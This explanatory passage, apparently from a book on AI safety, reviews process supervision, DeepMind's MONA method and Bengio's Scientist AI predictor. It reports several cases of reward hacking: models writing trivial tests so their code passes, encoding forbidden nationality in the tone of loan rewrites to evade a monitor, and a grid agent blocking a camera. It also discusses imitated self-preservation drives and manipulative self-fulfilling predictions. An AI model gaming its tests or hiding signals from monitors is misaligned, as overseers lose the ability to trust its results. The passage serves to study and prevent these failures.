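
Rewarding each step instead of the final result is another way to stay close to human judgement. Jonathan Uesato and colleagues proposed this for language models in 2022 under the name process supervision, and Hunter Lightman and colleagues studied it further in 2023. A judge reading a solution to 17 × 24 line by line might mark it down for two errors, even if the errors cancel and the answer is right.

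Scoring individual steps isn't enough to prevent reward hacking, because ordinary RL adds up the scores. A system can take a harmless-looking step now that makes it easier to earn an undeserved reward later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this multi-step reward hacking and propose a method to prevent it. MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary RL maximises the whole return, while MONA scores an action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ only by

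$$r^I(s_t, a_t) + r^A(s_t, a_t)$$

$r^I$ is the immediate reward. $r^A$ is the approval of a judge, who estimates how useful the step will be for the rest of the task without seeing what happens afterwards. The system can still learn long plans, but only if the judge thinks their steps are sensible.

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested MONA in three small settings. In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming task and then code that had to pass them. A judge checked that each test was correct, but not that the tests covered the whole task. For example, if the task is to recognise prime numbers, ten tests that use only primes are all correct, and a program that always answers "prime" passes them.

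Suppose easy tests and thorough tests both earn a reward of 1, and the code written afterwards earns 1.0 on easy tests and 0.6 on thorough ones. Ordinary RL credits the test-writing step with 2.0 for easy tests and 1.6 for thorough ones, so the model learns to write easy tests. MONA credits that step with 1 in both cases, so easy tests have no advantage. In the experiment, ordinary RL produced trivial tests and bad code with a high measured reward. The MONA model's measured reward was lower, but its code did better on a separate set of good tests.

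In the second setting, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten version. The data was designed so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary RL, the model learned to hide nationality in its tone. It described a teacher's finances favourably when she was Welsh, but more doubtfully when she was English. The MONA model did about as well as possible without using nationality. When the researchers changed only the nationality in an application, the ordinary model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's stayed about the same.

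The third setting was a simulated grid with two boxes and a hole. Pushing a box into the hole added 1 point, each step subtracted 0.01, and the task ended when a camera detected a box going in. An agent trained with ordinary RL learned to block the camera with one box and then push both boxes into the hole, but one trained with MONA did not. The researchers also tried intermediate methods that planned a few steps ahead, and found that longer planning made the cheating more likely but often improved performance.

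The judge must not base its approval on real outcomes. In the loan setting, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the judge's forecast with the result of letting a fixed copy of the model finish the task. The hidden signals returned, because the first step could still influence the copy's decision.

MONA's main drawback is that it gives up good strategies that people don't understand. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game of its match against Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players but later proved to be brilliant. MONA would probably not have learned such a move, because a human judge would not have approved it. MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step, such as writing code that simply contains the expected answers to the tests. The system still has an incentive to make a step look better to the judge than it is.

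The evidence for MONA comes from two-step tasks with language models and a simple grid. A coding agent may issue hundreds of commands in one task, and a judge would need to rate each command, or groups of commands small enough to understand. Farquhar and colleagues think better monitoring is usually enough for current systems, so they don't recommend using MONA yet. They intend it for systems whose mistakes people can no longer reliably detect.

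Developers can also stop training when they no longer trust their safeguards. OpenAI, for example, paused some of its RL training for two weeks in August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face. A pause gives a company time to seal its test environments and remove known flaws. But if it then resumes with the same rewards, training will favour the same behaviour as before.

### A predictor without goals

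Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, wants to avoid both imitation and outcome training. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and others proposed Scientist AI, which would estimate how likely statements about the world are to be true without trying to change the world. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues give a formal argument for its safety in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026). Most of them work at LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio helps lead, or at universities and research institutes.

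The paper is less optimistic about imitation than Cohen and Hutter are, although Cohen is one of its authors. It warns that a system trained to reproduce human text may also pick up human drives such as self-preservation. Both positions can be right, because an imitator that resisted being shut down could do serious harm without causing extinction.

The design has three parts:

1. **Preparing the data.** Software records most text as something a person said, rather than as a fact. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company that says its product is safe. The system records that the company made the statement, and whether the product is safe remains a separate question.
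2. **Training the predictor.** A network learns to estimate the probability that a statement is true, given the evidence. Training never rewards it for what happens after people act on a prediction, a condition that Bengio and colleagues call consequence invariance.
3. **Using the predictions.** Separate code, which people can inspect, decides what to do with each prediction. Before it releases an answer or carries out an action, it asks the predictor how likely this is to cause harm, and it withholds anything too risky.

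Consequence invariance is meant to remove an AI's reason to manipulate people. Suppose an AI predicts that a bank will fail, and the bank then fails because the prediction makes its customers panic. If training rewarded the AI for being right, it could learn to make alarming predictions that come true because people believe them. A Scientist AI trains on a fixed set of data, so the effects of its predictions never feed back into its training.

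Bengio and colleagues also argue that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor by accident. To cause serious harm, the predictor would have to underestimate the danger in many separate answers in a coordinated way. If this took 20 answers, and a poor predictor independently underestimated each danger one time in ten, all 20 errors would occur together once in $10^{20}$ cases. Training would not push towards this combination, since it doesn't reward the predictor for the effects of its answers.

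Errors in one network aren't independent, though. A predictor that misunderstands one kind of chemical could underestimate the danger in every answer about it. The proof also assumes that dangerous predictors are initially rare. It measures harm by what an ideal predictor would expect from the same data, so it doesn't cover dangers that the data don't reveal. Bengio and colleagues specify what the data preparation should achieve but don't provide a finished method.

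The idealised Bayesian predictor is uncertain in new situations. This caused trouble for the KL penalty, because a predictor that imitates people can't rule out bad actions, and an RL agent can exploit this. The same uncertainty is useful for predicting harm. If the predictor can't rule out harm, the code that uses it is more likely to refuse.

A predictor that only answers questions can't run a laboratory or fix a computer network. To make it act, someone could write a program that lists possible actions, uses the predictor to find the one most likely to double a company's profits, and carries it out. That program pursues an outcome even though the predictor has no goal. If the program compares enough actions, it will tend to find those whose benefits the predictor overestimates or whose harms it underestimates, just as other kinds of search find flaws in a scorer. LawZero's *An AI that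 Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) acknowledges that its safety argument doesn't by itself cover larger agents built on the predictor, and says the organisation is now working on them.

The harm check should block some dangerous plans, but its reliability is disputed. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) applies theorems about filters to Scientist AI and concludes that the predictor can't reliably block every harmful prompt to a more powerful agent. The paper adds that if the predictor has to be as intelligent as the agent it guards, it is unclear why anyone would use the untrusted agent at all. One reason might be that the agent already exists and is good at long tasks, so adding a check is easier than replacing it. The predictor is then useful as an extra safeguard, but the agent's own training still determines how often it proposes something dangerous.
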